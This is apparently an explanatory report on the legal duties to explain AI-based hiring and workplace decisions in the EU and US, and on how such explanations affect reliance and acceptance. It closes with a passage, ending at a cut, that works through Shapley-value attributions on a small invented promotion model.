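# Explaining AI-Based Personnel Decisions: Legal Requirements and Effects on Acceptance

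## What AI does in personnel decisions, and what it means to explain one

A personnel decision is a decision about a worker or an applicant, such as whom to hire, promote or dismiss, who works on Saturday, and who gets a good rating or a raise. Employers increasingly make such decisions with software that scores, ranks or predicts. Some of this software follows rules that a programmer wrote, but much of it uses machine learning, in which a program learns from past data how, for example, the contents of a CV relate to later success in the job.

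Laws in Europe and parts of the United States now require many employers to disclose these tools or explain their results. Many people also hope that explanations will lead applicants, employees and managers to trust and accept the tools. *Introducing a Multi-Stakeholder Perspective on Opacity, Transparency and Strategies to Reduce Opacity* (Langer and König, 2021) describes the idea that opacity hinders adequate trust as a common assumption. It also cites studies in which people reacted better to less information, so whether explanations have the hoped-for effect needs testing.

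### From résumé ranking to dismissal

In hiring, employers mostly use AI early, before an applicant has met anyone. More than 30 employers described their practice to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, for its 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*. According to the chapter *Key findings*, employers use software to score and rank CVs and written applications, to score answers to interview questions from text or conversation transcripts, and to estimate an applicant's fit from games and psychometric tests. The number of applications is a large part of the reason. One company in the chapter's examples gets about 10,000 for 100 apprentice and graduate places.

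Formally, nearly all of these tools only inform or recommend, and a person decides. How much influence that person has in practice depends on the number of applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that passed through one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model converts their play into a score between 0 and 1. Scores below 0.5 are labelled "do not recommend", which happens to 41.8% of applications on average. The employer formally still has the choice, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read, and employers typically reject the people whom the model does not recommend. The paper therefore treats the label as equivalent to a rejection. This is an inference about what employers do with the label, but it is hard to dispute at such volumes.

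The ICO reached much the same view after hearing from employers. Most of them told the regulator that their tools only supported decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose screen shows every candidate as red, amber or green. She reads the green applications carefully, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. If a recruiter weighs every candidate's score against their answers and CV, the ICO counts the decisions as hers. Some decisions in a hiring round can therefore be solely automated while others are not, even when the same tool is used for all of them. The ICO does not apply this distinction to simple yes/no filters, such as a question about the right to work in the country, because they enforce a fixed rule without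 evaluating the candidate.

After hiring, the role of software varies more. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, covers software that allocates schedules, sets targets, and rewards or sanctions performance. Not all of this software is AI. A shift planner, as Langer and König point out, may run entirely on programmed rules. It produces a finished roster, which is a recommendation if a manager edits it before publishing and a decision if it goes straight to staff. A performance tool usually condenses records of someone's work into a score for the manager who writes the appraisal. On gig platforms such as Uber, the same kind of score can directly affect pay and the next assignment. The role of software varies most in dismissal. In an office, a low rating may be one item in a file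 that a manager reads, while on some platforms software removes and replaces workers who do not follow its instructions, without any human review.

Newer systems, which can search for candidates and write to them, blur the scale further. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) therefore distinguish what the software may do in the workflow (observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval, or execute it) from who has authority over the final employment decision. A program may conduct an interview by itself while a person still decides whom to hire. Zhao and Wei found that none of the 40 works they coded establishes that software can safely hold the final authority.

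### Three things an employer might tell a rejected applicant

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, a model ranks them, and the top 20 get an interview. One applicant ranks 40th and is rejected. The employer might tell her that it used AI. It might add that the model ranks applicants by experience, certificates and languages. Or it might explain why her CV ranked 40th.

The first two messages are matters of transparency, which means telling people that an employer uses a system, on what data, by what criteria and with what results. The last message is an explanation, an account given to a particular person of why a system produced an output or of how it works in general. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to its output. An applicant can work out her own score if the model adds two points for each year of experience and five for a certificate,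 but neither she nor the developers can do so if a neural network has processed the full text of her CV. Interpretability depends on the reader as much as on the model. Langer and König note that even a linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models, can be opaque to someone with no background in statistics.

An employer can be perfectly transparent about using a model that nobody can interpret. It can also keep a simple points system secret. And a vendor can attach explanations to an uninterpretable model after the fact, which raises the question of their faithfulness: how accurately an explanation reports what actually drove the output. (Usage varies in the literature, and many writers let "transparency" cover all of this.)

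Explanations also differ in scope. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025), a study of recruiting dashboards, uses the standard distinction between global explanations, which clarify the logic of a whole model, and local explanations, which justify a single result. For example, "Experience counts most, then certificates" is a global explanation, while "Your lack of a certificate counted against you most" is a local one. An applicant cannot work out the local explanation from the global one, because the criterion with the most weight overall may have played no part in her case.

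Two kinds of local explanation recur in the research. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the difference between a person's score and a reference score, such as the average applicant's. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the outcome, for example that an applicant would have got an interview with one more year of experience. A placebic explanation is a justification that carries no useful information but reassures people simply because it is given, such as "You ranked 40th because other candidates matched the profile more closely."

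### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Writing on these tools often fails to distinguish the assessed person from the tool user. The assessed person is the applicant or employee the decision is about. The tool user is the recruiter, manager or planner who sees the output and decides what to do with it. Langer and König add the organisations that deploy a system, its developers, and regulators, and they count works councils among the regulators. Worker representatives should be a separate group, though, because they bargain with employers, while regulators check compliance.

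An assessed person may want to contest the decision or to do better next time, and these purposes call for different information. To contest it, she needs the actual reasons for the decision, including those she could never change, because one of them may be unlawful or rest on an error in her data. To improve, she needs a counterfactual, meaning a change within her power that would have led to a different result. Advice on how to gain a few points is of little use if the same CV can gain or lose them by chance. When the campaign group Privacy International submitted identical CVs to two commercial platforms for *Humanless Resources?*, the scores differed from one submission to the next.

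The tool user has to judge whether a recommendation about a candidate is any good, and commercial products do not always help. Kalff and Simbeck describe a vendor's dashboard on which the top-ranked candidate has an A grade but a markedly lower skill match than the candidates below, with nothing to show how the grade and the match fit together. The tool user often has to pass the explanation on as well, because employees ask their manager about a bad rating.

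Worker representatives negotiate over whether the employer may introduce a tool, what data it may use and what consequences may follow from its output. They need to know how the whole system works and affects the workforce, more than why one colleague was given a particular roster. Auditors and regulators check for errors, discrimination and breaches of law, so they need records and outcomes by group. Bommasani and colleagues found racial disparities only by comparing selection rates for each position, and an explanation of a single rejection would not have revealed them.

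These needs can conflict, because a precise account of the scoring helps an applicant contest her result but also helps the next applicant game the test. Langer and König list such gaming among the reasons employers deliberately keep systems opaque, along with trade secrets and control over workers.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is how far a person's decisions actually follow the system's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that the two differ, since someone can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers on trust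 scales accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how far they followed the advice.

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so more reliance is not always better. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Suppose a recruiter must invite or reject each of 100 applicants, and the system recommends the right choice for 80 and the wrong one for 20. Because she has only two options, she decides correctly whenever she overrides a wrong recommendation.

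| What the recruiter sees | Follows right advice (of 80) | Follows wrong advice (of 20) | Follows the tool in total | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 70 | 6 | 76 | 70 + 14 = 84 |
| Recommendation with a plausible reason every time | 75 | 16 | 91 | 75 + 4 = 79 |
| Recommendation with a reason that exposes weak cases | 76 | 2 | 78 | 76 + 18 = 94 |

When given the plausible reasons, the recruiter relies on the tool in 91 cases instead of 76 and makes five fewer right decisions. She now does worse than the tool would have done alone. A vendor who measured only how often she followed the tool would call these explanations a success. The vendor would hardly notice the explanations in the last row, which are far more useful but raise her reliance by only two cases.

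Something similar happens with real people. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants adopted correct advice more often when they saw explanations that included examples than when they saw feature-based ones. But when the AI was wrong, those who saw examples were also less likely to keep their own correct answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a survey of earlier experiments, cites evidence that having an explanation can raise trust regardless of its quality.

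Acceptance is the willingness to use a tool or to be subject to it. Researchers measure it by stated intention, by behaviour (such as whether a manager keeps using the program or an applicant withdraws) or by the absence of objections. Reliance, in the sense above, hardly applies to the people being assessed, because they have no advice to follow or override. They can only accept or refuse the assessment, and often they have no real option to refuse. An applicant who needs the job will finish the automated interview whatever she thinks of it, so her silence is weak evidence of acceptance and no evidence of trust.

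This complicates any claim that a team has accepted a tool. Shift-planning software has a user, the manager who approves the roster, and subjects, the colleagues who work it. The manager may like the hours it saves while the colleagues resent having to work Saturdays. But some gig workers, according to Langer and König, prefer software to a human boss because they feel more autonomous. One person can be both user and subject, such as a team leader who plans shifts with one program and is rated by another. Subjects' objections can also keep managers from using a tool. In five of the OECD's six countries, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that managers at firms without such tools gave for not having them.

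### What each kind of evidence can settle

Statutes and official guidance establish what an employer must disclose and to whom. They do not show whether employers comply or whether disclosure builds trust, as legislators may hope. Technical tests can show whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but readers may still not understand a faithful explanation. Theories of fairness and trust give reasons to expect an effect and suggest when it should appear, but they cannot establish how large it is.

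Experiments are the best source on cause and effect, because random assignment separates the effect of an explanation from other differences between people. Experiments on assessed persons are often vignette studies, in which participants react to a hypothetical situation. These can establish what changes a stated reaction, but participants have no job at stake, and saying they would withdraw an application has no consequences for them. Experiments on tool users can count right and wrong decisions, which makes them the only direct test of appropriate reliance. They tend to be unrealistic, however. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI. Hiring also lacks established correct answers to score decisions against. Zhao and Wei warn against treating recruiters' judgments as the truth, since recruiters disagree with one another and may repeat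 old inequities. *Explainable AI in employment decision-making* (Fabeyo, 2025) found only 22 works on the subject that met its review criteria, so some of the evidence on tool users has to come from tasks other than hiring.

Workplace studies, unlike experiments, involve real managers and colleagues who are affected by the results. However, they usually cover only a few sites, and an employer that introduces explanations may well introduce training and consultation at the same time, which makes the effect of the explanations hard to isolate. Surveys reach far more people and record what they say they want or fear. The OECD, however, surveyed managers, whose reports about workers' concerns are second-hand.

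Audits, compliance records and court cases show what employers do, but the employers they cover are not representative. Those that spoke to the ICO did so voluntarily, and probably include few of the worst. Court cases are skewed the other way, because each one begins with a person who objected and had the means to sue. Many people who did not sue may have been content with the decision, or may never have learned that a model had ranked them.

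## What European and American law requires employers to disclose

Whether a rejected applicant learns that a model ranked her depends on where she applied and how much a person was involved in the decision. Some laws entitle her only to a notice that the employer uses AI, while others entitle her to the criteria, the reasons for her own result, or human review. Hardly any entitle her to a technical explanation of the model. The most extensive duty to provide one, in the EU's AI Act, requires the software maker to give it to the employer.

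### Decisions that software takes alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018 and covers job applicants and employees as well as customers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or similarly serious ones. The preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example.

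Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by statute, or based on the person's explicit consent. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 accept that the contract exception may cover an employer that needs automated screening to shortlist candidates from tens of thousands of applications. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must still let applicants obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision.

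Articles 13 to 15 require employers to inform applicants about such decisions. When the employer collects data from an applicant, it must tell her that it will decide automatically, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the likely consequences. If the employer gets the data elsewhere, such as from a networking site, it normally has up to a month to provide this information. Article 15 entitles her to the same information on request, usually within a month. The wording is nearly identical, but before the decision the employer can only describe how its system works in general, while a request made after a rejection can cover the actual result.

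Nearly all hiring tools formally only make recommendations, so these duties would rarely apply if "solely" were read literally. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that reading in December 2023. The case concerned a bank that had refused a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to conclude, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise SCHUFA, which knew the logic behind the score, would not have had to explain it, and the bank could not have done so.

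The reasoning in SCHUFA could easily extend to a vendor's "do not recommend" label that employers treat as a rejection. But the case was about credit, and the court did not define "strongly". Hiring vendors also usually process data on the employer's behalf, so in most cases the employer would have to provide the explanation, even though it did not build the model.

### What the explanation must contain

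The SCHUFA ruling left open how much the affected person may find out. The CJEU answered that question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator had refused the contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. When asked for an explanation, the company gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but this information indicated that she was creditworthy enough for the contract.

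The Austrian court hearing the case appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose much more, including the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to the customer for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check its explanation against them.

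The CJEU, however, held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the GDPR, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must meet this requirement even if its model is complex. The national court could, for instance, accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

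This last option is close to a counterfactual explanation. The applicant in 40th place might be told that the model used her experience, certificates and languages, and that one more certificate would have put her in the top 20. She could understand this without knowing statistics, but it would help her less in contesting the decision, because it might leave out a factor she cannot change, such as a gap in her CV from parental leave.

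The words "actually applied" matter as much as the demand for plain language. If the real result differed from the one the company had reported to the customer, the CJEU held, the company has to explain the difference. A pleasant and readable story about a score is therefore not compliant if the model worked in another way. (Some explanation techniques have trouble meeting this standard.)

The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion for trade secrets, such as the Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Vendors may therefore still be able to protect their formulas.

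### The AI Act: duties that survive a human decision

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems by their intended use and depends less on whether a person made the final choice. It places the strictest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". Point 4 of its Annex III, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers systems used to make decisions on working conditions, promotion and dismissal, to monitor and evaluate workers, and to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits.

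The European Commission's *Employment* classifies a tool that scores CVs and lists the "top 5 candidates" as high-risk even if recruiters may override it, because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. It classifies a shift scheduler that gives the best slots to workers with good punctuality records and customer ratings the same way. Desk-booking software and a training tool that shows quiz results only to the employee are outside the high-risk category. A program that only arranges interview times is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. By this logic, a roster program that looks only at opening hours and staff availability would probably not be high-risk either.

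For these systems the act creates four separate information duties:

- **Maker to employer.** The system must be transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. The instructions must state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups.
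- **Employer to workforce.** Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it. This is paragraph 7 of the European Commission's *Article 26*.
- **Employer to the person assessed.** Paragraph 11 of the same article requires notice to anyone about whom the system makes or helps to make decisions, which brings in job applicants. It sets no moment for the notice.
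- **Employer to the person who asks why.** The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Neither notice under Article 26 has to include criteria or reasons. Article 13 is more technical, but it requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so makers do not have to build in a function that explains each result. Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision more than of the model. A recruiter could say that the tool ranked the application 40th, that she read only the top 20, and that missing certificates counted most against it. That would cover the system's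 role and probably the main elements of the decision, without explaining how the model computes its ranking.

All of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delays some of them, citing late technical standards and late national supervision. For the systems in Annex III, it moves Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 26, to 2 December 2027. It does not move Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and so keeps the original date of 2 August 2026 given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*.

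The right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies on paper, but almost certainly not in practice. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation to the member states on its proposal for the delay, states that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect because nobody is yet subject to it. A claimant could argue that Annex III lists the systems whatever the status of Article 6, and the presentation does not bind a court, but the Commission's reading fits the text better.

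Article 111, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, also exempts high-risk systems already in use on the act's starting date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that installs a ranking tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Because vendors often update machine-learning products, the number of private employers that can avoid the duty depends on what counts as a significant change.

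### Platform workers and works councils

The most detailed rules in Europe protect people who work through platforms such as Uber. The Platform Work Directive (EU) 2024/2831 has a chapter on algorithmic management, much of which covers the genuinely self-employed as well as employees.

Article 9 requires a platform to disclose that it uses automated monitoring or decision-making, what kinds of decisions the systems make or support, what data they use, and the main parameters with their relative importance. The platform must also state its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. Workers receive this information in writing by their first working day, and their representatives receive a fuller version before the platform introduces a system. People in a selection procedure must receive the information before the procedure starts.

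Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of individual decisions without undue delay, from a contact person with the competence and authority to give one. This right also covers decisions that software only supported. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the measure takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to suspend or end someone's work. The directive combines criteria, individual reasons and human review, whereas the other laws mostly provide only one of these.

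A directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and most member states missed it. A driver in one of those countries generally cannot rely on the directive against a private platform. She can still rely on the GDPR and any protections in her country's own law.

Since 2021, Spain's Workers' Statute has required companies, not only platforms, to tell the works council the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. This duty does not extend to explaining an individual worker's roster or rating.

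### The United States: a city and three states

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that screen candidates for hiring or promotion, since July 2023. An employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using such a tool and tell them which job qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The employer must also commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results.

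The audit compares groups by an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, though discrimination law applies separately. The public learns from the audit how groups fare. A rejected candidate learns the criteria but not why she failed to meet them.

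Illinois requires less information but covers more decisions. House Bill 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act and took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in a way that results in discrimination. It also requires them to give notice that they use AI for purposes ranging from recruitment and promotion to discipline and discharge, but it gives no one a right to the reasons for a decision. The statute describes the recipient of the notice as "an employee", even though the purposes include recruitment, and leaves the details to rules from the state's Department of Human Rights.

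California has two sets of rules, which apply under different conditions. The state's privacy agency has adopted regulations on automated decisions under the consumer privacy law, which also protects applicants and employees of larger businesses. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. Before using a tool for decisions such as hiring, pay, work allocation or dismissal, they have to explain how it works, which categories of personal information affect its output and how they use that output. Afterwards, an individual can ask for the logic that produced her result. Businesses may withhold trade secrets. The regulations apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a decision if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide otherwise.

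Senate Bill 947, the other California law, covers discipline and dismissal, so it does not help applicants whom a model screens out. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reports that it was enacted on 30 September 2026. It prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system for such decisions. According to *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an account of the bill by the employers' law firm CDF Labor Law, employers that rely primarily on such a system must give the worker a notice and access to data, and a human must review the case. These duties start on 1 July 2027. The California State Assembly's *SB 947*, an analysis of an earlier version, defines the relevant output broadly, to include any information, prediction, score or recommendation that a system generates.

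Colorado's 2024 AI act required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, and was to take effect on 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April. The Colorado General Assembly then replaced it with SB26-189, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*. The law firm Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision-making technology* describes the change as a move from risk management and impact assessments to disclosure and individual rights.

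Colorado's governor signed SB26-189 on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. The law requires notices and gives people the right to request their personal data and have errors corrected. Correction is a modest but practical remedy. If a model has read a three-year job as a three-month job, the applicant needs access to the data more than an explanation of the model's weights.

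### The duties side by side

The table leaves out the exceptions. "Person" means the applicant or worker whom the decision concerns.

| Law | Who must receive the information | What they must receive | When | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Person | Existence of solely automated decisions, their logic and likely consequences | At collection of the data, or normally within a month if the data come from elsewhere | May 2018 |
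| GDPR, Article 15 | Person | The same, including the procedure and principles actually applied to her data | On request, normally within a month | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Employer, from the maker | Purpose, accuracy, limits, help in interpreting output | With the system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Workers and their representatives | That a high-risk system will be used on them | Before use | 2 December 2027 |
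| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Person, including applicants | That she is subject to a high-risk system | No set time | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request | Formally 2 August 2026, in practice 2 December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 9 | Platform workers, candidates, representatives | Types of decision, data, main parameters and their importance | By the first working day; for candidates, before selection starts | When national law is in place (due 2 December 2026) |
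| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Platform worker | Reasons for her own case, and a review on request | Without undue delay; in writing by the day a suspension takes effect | As above |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Candidates living in the city; the public | Use of the tool and the characteristics it assesses; audit results | Ten business days before use; audit every year | Enforced since July 2023 |
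| Illinois, HB 3773 | Employees | That the employer uses AI for listed purposes | Left to state rules | 1 January 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Person | How the tool works; on request, the logic behind her result | Before use, and on request | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | Worker facing discipline or dismissal | Notice, access to data and human review | When the employer relies primarily on the system | 1 July 2027 |
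| Colorado, SB26-189 | Person | Notice, access to her data, correction | Notice as the act prescribes; data on request | 1 January 2027 |

Much of the practical difference comes from how each law treats the person who looks at the score. Suppose a recruiter sees that an applicant scored 41 out of 100, spends three minutes on her CV and rejects her.

If those three minutes were a real assessment, EU law does not treat the decision as solely automated, and Article 15 does not entitle the applicant to the logic behind it. She can still obtain her score of 41 points, because the general right of access covers personal data that the company itself generated, as the CJEU pointed out about the Austrian customer's credit profile. However, she may not learn what the score means. From December 2027, Article 86 should fill part of that gap, since it requires only that the employer based the decision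 on the system's output.

California's privacy regulations would not apply if the recruiter understood the score and had the authority to ignore it. New York's law applies if the score was the only criterion, counted for more than any other, or was used to overrule the recruiter's own conclusion. An employer can easily persuade itself that none of these conditions was met, and few outsiders could show otherwise.

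Colorado has dealt with this problem most directly. Its rules of November 2026 presume that a score influenced the decision if the reviewer saw it, so an employer cannot avoid the law just by having a recruiter review the model's score before rejecting an applicant. This seems the most realistic approach, given how the manager in the ICO's example treated the applications that her screen showed in red. Its drawback is that a recruiter who read the CV carefully and disregarded the score initially faces the same presumption as one who only glanced at the CV.

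### Is there a general right to explanation?

Lawyers have argued since before the GDPR applied about whether it gives people a right to an explanation of a decision. The dispute began because Recital 71, part of the preamble, says that a person should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but Article 22, the binding provision, does not mention an explanation. It lists human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to contest the decision.

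In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that the legislators left out a right to explanation on purpose. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot create a right that the articles lack. They read the "logic involved" in Articles 13 to 15 as a general description of how the system works, partly because the same phrase governs notices that a company must give before any decision exists. On this reading, the applicant could learn that certificates count, but not how they affected the decision in her case.

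Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it. The GDPR gives people the right to contest a decision, but that right is hard to use without knowing the reasons. Selbst and Powles cared more that the resulting right serve this purpose than whether it was called a right to explanation.

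The CJEU has largely adopted the second position. It reasoned from the right to contest, used recital 71 to support its interpretation, and found in Article 15 "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It is therefore no longer tenable to claim that the GDPR contains no such right. But the ruling concerns solely automated decisions, so the sceptics were right that there is no general right to an explanation of every decision involving an algorithm. This limit matters a good deal in employment because most employers say that their algorithms only contribute to decisions.

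Article 86 of the AI Act moves closer to a general right to explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for it, and BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) argues that people must always be able to get a meaningful explanation of AI-driven decisions that affect them individually, and that the explanation must enable them to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 is narrower, covering only the uses listed in Annex III, with one exception. It also allows for restrictions in other laws and applies only so far as EU law does not already provide the right. It does not specify how detailed the "main elements" must be. The courts could read them in the light of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and require an account specific enough to contest, but the wording would also allow them to accept a short paragraph about the employer's procedure.

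Another objection is that a right to explanation may be the wrong goal. Edwards and Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that an explanation is often not the remedy a person needs, and that the burden of using it falls on individuals with little time or expertise. New York's published audits and the Spanish works council's right to information put less of that burden on the applicant. But she cannot learn from them why she was ranked 40th, so they work better as a supplement to individual explanations than as a replacement.

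### What the laws are meant to achieve

Acceptance hardly appears among the purposes of these duties. According to the CJEU, the GDPR requires information about automated decisions mainly so that people can express their view and contest the result. The Platform Work Directive aims to improve working conditions and protect personal data. The AI Act treats employment systems as high-risk because they can affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights (*Recital 57*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Advance notice to the workforce is meant to protect fundamental rights (*Recital 92*, Mishcon de Reya). The information that makers owe employers has a more practical aim, which is to counter opacity and help employers meet their own obligations (*Recital 72*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

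In the United States, New York and Illinois legislated against discrimination. California's SB 947 is meant to keep humans in control. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, said in a statement from his office that it would ensure that businesses "do not rely entirely on robo bosses" to fire or discipline workers.

One aim of the AI Act as a whole is related to acceptance. The opening recital of the European Parliament and Council's 2026 regulation includes among the act's aims "to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI". The assumption seems to be that people and companies will use AI more readily if the law makes it safer. But this aim applies to the whole act, including its rules on accuracy, data and oversight, and nothing in Article 86 makes the right to an explanation depend on whether explanations reassure anyone. Under the GDPR, an explanation that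 leads a rejected applicant to find an error and file a complaint has served its purpose, even if she trusts the tool less than before.

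## How explanations of a personnel model are produced, and how faithful they are

To describe the procedure it "actually applied", as the CJEU requires, a company has to know what its model did. It can read this from the scoring rules if the model is simple, but for a complex model, developers usually run a second program that probes the model from outside and estimates how it produced its output.

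A small invented model can illustrate the common techniques. It scores employees for promotion on whether they hold a certain certificate (C) and whether they have at least three years' tenure (T). The pass mark is 70.

| The employee has | Score | Promoted? |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 40 | no |
| the certificate only | 60 | no |
| three years' tenure only | 50 | no |
| both | 80 | yes |

The certificate adds 20 points for a newcomer but 30 for someone with three years' tenure. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Interactions cause many of the difficulties described below, and real models contain far more interactions than this example.

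### Models that people can read directly

The table is the entire model, so it needs no further explanation. Haag (2026) calls such methods intrinsic in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, unlike post hoc methods, which developers apply to a model after training it. Linear formulas, points systems and short decision trees are also intrinsic. An explanation read directly from such a model is faithful by construction because it is the model itself.

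Models quickly become unreadable as they take in more facts, though. A complete table for 20 yes/no facts would have more than a million rows. A simple points system for the same 20 facts fits on a page, but only because it ignores interactions between them. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a linear formula with hundreds of inputs explains little to anyone, even if every weight is visible.

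### Shapley values

Feature attribution is the usual way to explain a model that is too large to read. The attribution techniques Fabeyo found most often in the hiring literature are SHAP and LIME. SHAP builds on Shapley values, a game-theory formula for dividing joint earnings among the players who produced them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the model's inputs as the players and its output as the earnings.

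An employee with both the certificate and the tenure scores 80, while a colleague with neither scores 40. The method divides this 40-point difference by adding the two facts to the colleague's profile one at a time. If the certificate is added first, it raises the score from 40 to 60, and tenure then raises it to 80, so each contributes 20 points. If tenure is added first, it contributes 10 points and the certificate 30. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the method averages them. The certificate's share is (20 + 30)/2 = 25 points and tenure's is (20 + 10)/2 = 15, which add up to the 40-point difference.

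For any number of inputs n, the share φᵢ of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the employee's values and the rest have the reference values. The sum covers every such S, including the empty set. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always 1/2, so the certificate's share is ½(60 − 40) + ½(80 − 50) = 25.

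Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division meets three conditions: the shares add up to the difference, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to an improvised division, but 25 points is still hard to interpret, because an employee who gets the certificate gains either 20 or 30 points, depending on her tenure.

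The shares also depend on whom the employee is compared with:

| Reference | Reference score | Points to divide | Certificate | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with neither | 40 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Employee with the certificate only | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Employee with tenure only | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Average of all four types, equally common | 57.5 | 22.5 | 13.75 | 8.75 |

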